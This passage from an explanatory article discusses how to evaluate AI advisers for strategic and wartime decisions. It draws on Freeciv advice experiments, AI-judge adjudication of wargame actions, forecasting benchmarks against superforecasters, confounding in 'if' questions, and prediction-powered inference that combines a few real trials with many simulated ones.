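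Its average score was 157.5 without advice. Advice from its own copy raised the score by 6.5 points (95% interval −4.2 to 17.3), and advice from Kimi raised it by 3.3 (−8.5 to 15.1). Both intervals include zero, so the advice may not have helped. If the true gain were 6.5 points, a trial would need roughly 400 worlds to have a good chance of detecting it.

A second experiment looked at single decisions in 36 worlds. The player wrote a plan, then revised it either alone or with advice from one of four models. The researchers carried out each version four times from the same saved game, for 20 turns each time. These are the average gains over the plans that the player revised alone:

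| Adviser | Gain in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |

Again, none of the four clearly helped on average, but the advisers did produce some good plans. The researchers used two trial runs to choose the best plan in each world and two further runs to score it. Adding the advisers' plans to the candidates raised that score by 2.36 points (0.80 to 4.19), while choosing plans by the advisers' own forecasts brought no clear gain. An adviser that suggests useful plans could therefore help a staff even if it can't identify the best one, but the staff would need a good simulator to compare them, since plans can't be tried and undone in a real crisis.

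In one case, advice from Opus made a large difference. The player had nine cities and 83 gold, and an enemy fleet was nearby. It planned to give up two undefended cities because it had read that their chance of falling was 100%. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing them if the enemy attacked, and that an attack was far from certain. It also suggested buying a defender for a third city, which would cut that city's chance of falling to an attack from 81% to 3%. The player bought the defender and sent another unit to one of the two cities it had given up.

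On average, the original plan lost 59 points, while the revised plan lost 37 and saved two more cities. Opus's advice was useful because it corrected a specific mistake, but its forecast was far too optimistic. It had predicted a score of about 155 for the original plan, which finished between 83 and 111.

Li and colleagues picked this case afterwards, partly because the revision had worked, so the 22 points are not a typical gain. They also describe a failure, in which Sol put the chance of losing any city at only 7% but recommended higher taxes and more defences. The player followed this advice, raising taxes further than Sol had suggested. No city fell under either plan, and the player finished 8 points lower on average.

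A 7% risk would produce four safe runs about 75% of the time, so four runs without a loss don't prove that the precautions were foolish. But even if Sol's 7% estimate was right and the precautions removed the risk completely, they were worth giving up 8 points only if the player would otherwise have stood to lose at least 114 points (8/0.07), almost two thirds of the final score. An adviser that states a risk should also compare what the player would give up for a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

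### Expert review and its AI substitutes

Experts can judge an adviser's reasons before anyone knows how its plan turned out, which protects them from outcome bias. Organisers can keep the review blind by putting AI and human plans into the same format and hiding who wrote them.

Organisers can also check the reviewers by planting errors in the plans, such as a tanker that arrives after the aircraft have run out of fuel. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing a good share of the real ones too. A review still can't show that a plan would work, because the experts may all share the same mistaken belief about the enemy.

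In a game, a computer can check some of the reasoning. Li and colleagues had five models predict both an outcome and the steps leading to it, then compared the predictions with the game's records. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the model and method, the prediction of the outcome beat a simple forecast based on past trends, but the predictions of the steps did not. These outcome predictions could easily have been lucky, and a score based only on outcomes would have counted them as successes.

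If three experts each spend half an hour on each of 100 plans, the review takes 150 hours, so organisers will be tempted to use AI judges instead. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) summarises research showing that these judges' verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, and that they tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. Showing the plans in both orders, limiting their length and using a judge from a different developer should reduce these problems. AI judges can still be useful, since GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in one well-known test.

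Epstein argues that evaluators should also learn from wargame adjudication, which faced a similar problem long before AI. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to settle what each attack achieved. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgement, because the rules were too slow. Today's handbooks describe both methods and a compromise between them:

- **Rigid:** fixed rules decide the result.
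- **Semi-rigid:** the rules suggest a result, and the umpire can adjust it.
- **Free:** the umpire decides.

Epstein compared these methods using 378 actions from nine games of his own project's exercise about an AI security incident. For each action, a player claimed some chance of success, the adjudicator set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein then had AI judges set new targets for the same actions but kept the original dice rolls, so any change in the results came from the judge.

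In one example, the player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein also ran the same judges again on the same actions to see how often they contradicted themselves:

| Judge | Results changed, semi-rigid | Results changed, free |
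|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Switching from one judge to the other changed the result only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should therefore give the judge a rule to start from before considering which AI to use.

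A pass rate can hide this inconsistency. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Two AI judges settling the actions in a wargame could similarly report nearly the same success rate while disagreeing about which plans worked.

Conclusions that rest on few rulings are especially fragile. One of the exercise's findings, which depended on 15 rulings, appeared in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, appeared in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one repeat run, where it appeared in eight.

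The judges also gave little indication of which rulings were doubtful. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement within the panel didn't predict which results would differ from the rulebook's.

The experiment measured how stable the rulings were but had no correct answers to compare them with. Rulings from a rulebook are always consistent, but under this one, players who claimed a higher chance of success got an easier target, so it could consistently reward exaggeration.

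AI evaluators could copy several precautions from wargaming, such as recording the reason for each ruling, rotating the umpires and using the median of a panel's estimates. Epstein adds that evaluators should publish an "adjudication statement" giving the method, the exact judge and instructions, the results of any human check, how often the judge contradicts itself, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Evaluators could produce most of this from their existing records. Measuring how often the judge contradicts itself requires one more run, which is little work compared with 150 hours of experts' time.

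### Forecasting the real world

Forecasts test an adviser against real events, so a simulator's errors can't distort the result. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

The events used in a test must happen after the model's training data ends, or that data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research that found that telling a model to ignore such information doesn't reliably work. Testers can avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but then they have to wait for the outcomes.

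AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. An AI then won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a competition open to both humans and AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

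The newest direct comparison is also close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still scored higher than every individual AI system. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation. This limitation doesn't affect Wilson's comparison, which used new human forecasts.

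ForecastBench shows forecasters a prediction market's price for many of its questions, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing an adviser. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been given. None clearly did better after a correction for the number of entries tested. The AI system from Cassi and the human superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when Dominus tested them individually. An adviser should likewise get credit only for what it adds to the information its user already has.

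These headline results also combine geopolitics with subjects such as business and sport, so they don't show how well AI predicts wars. An older result, reported in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), shows why conflict forecasts need a separate test. GPT-4o had to predict whether conflicts would escalate in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and it answered "no" in all 120 cases. It was right 96% of the time, but it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

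A simple statistical formula that wasn't given the countries' names predicted all five wars. Its published score implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms, so it was right only about 86% of the time. Most governments would still prefer its warnings to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is now far out of date, but tests of geopolitical forecasting in newer models should also report missed wars and false alarms separately.

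### From forecasts to choices

A leader needs to know what will happen if she acts and if she doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top human forecasters on "if" questions, and a new test is under way.

Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can lead to bad advice. Suppose a government has faced 200 crises and sent an aircraft carrier to half of them, mostly the severe ones:

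| | With a carrier | Without a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crises | 20 crises, 5% led to war | 80 crises, 10% led to war |
| Severe crises | 80 crises, 30% led to war | 20 crises, 40% led to war |
| All crises | 25% led to war | 16% led to war |

Sending a carrier made war less likely in both kinds of crisis. But war was more common overall when the government sent one, because it usually did so when the danger was already high. A system could correctly forecast a 25% chance of war if the carrier sails and 16% if it stays. An adviser that treated the difference as the carrier's effect would wrongly recommend keeping it at home.

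Games are useful because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Li and colleagues did this in Freeciv, for example by giving a civilisation more gold or a new technology. Most of the 11 models they tested predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but predicted its size poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for always predicting no effect, the best model, Opus, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3.

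The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit as after a real one. An adviser with this fault might exaggerate the effect of every option it recommends. Some of the weakness came from missing knowledge, since giving Sol a game manual and a set of tools raised its score from −0.60 to 0.13.

Ordinary forecasting skill was also a poor guide to which models gave the best advice. Kimi was better than Opus at forecasting how a game would develop, but plans revised with Opus's advice scored 1.94 points higher on average (0.55 to 3.54). Only four models gave advice, so this shows that a better forecaster can give worse advice, but not how often that happens.

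Forecasting tests also start with a question that somebody else has written. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench doesn't test whether a system can work out what to ask. Nobody can estimate the probability that an ally will close its airfields until a strategist has noticed that it might. Good forecasts therefore don't show whether an adviser can find the right options and choose well among them, although poor forecasts are a good reason to distrust its judgement.

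### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Real trials are the best check on a simulator, but they are usually too expensive to run in large numbers. A method called prediction-powered inference combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. In its basic form, the estimate of real performance is

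(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first part is the average result of N simulated trials. The second part corrects that average, using n further scenarios that the testers run both in the simulator (fᵢ) and for real (Yᵢ).

Suppose an adviser's plans succeed in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The testers pick 40 more scenarios at random and run them in both the simulator and a live exercise. The plans succeed in 34 of the 40 in the simulator (85%) but only 26 in the exercise (65%). The simulator's success rate was 20 points higher, so the estimated live success rate for the original 1,000 scenarios is 80% minus 20 points, or 60%. This is lower than the 65% in the exercise because the 40 scenarios were slightly easier than the original 1,000.

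The method helps only if the simulator is right about individual scenarios often enough. If the simulator predicted all 26 real successes, the margin of error would be about 13 points, compared with 15 for the 40 exercises alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 55 exercises. But if the simulator wrongly predicted success in 14 scenarios and failure in 6, the margin would grow to 21 points, even though the totals would still be 34 simulated successes and 26 real ones. The testers would then do better to ignore the simulator.

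Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials this way, but found no benefit when the simulator differed too much from reality. The reduction is useful, but a simulator can't replace most of the real trials.

Testers must also choose the real trials at random. If an army holds exercises only in good weather, the correction may be wrong for storms. Even a perfect correction would show only how well war plans would do in exercises, where nobody is trying to kill the participants. The method suits business advice much better. A retailer could simulate a new pricing plan for 1,000 shops, try it in 40 chosen at random, and find out within a few months how far to trust the simulator.
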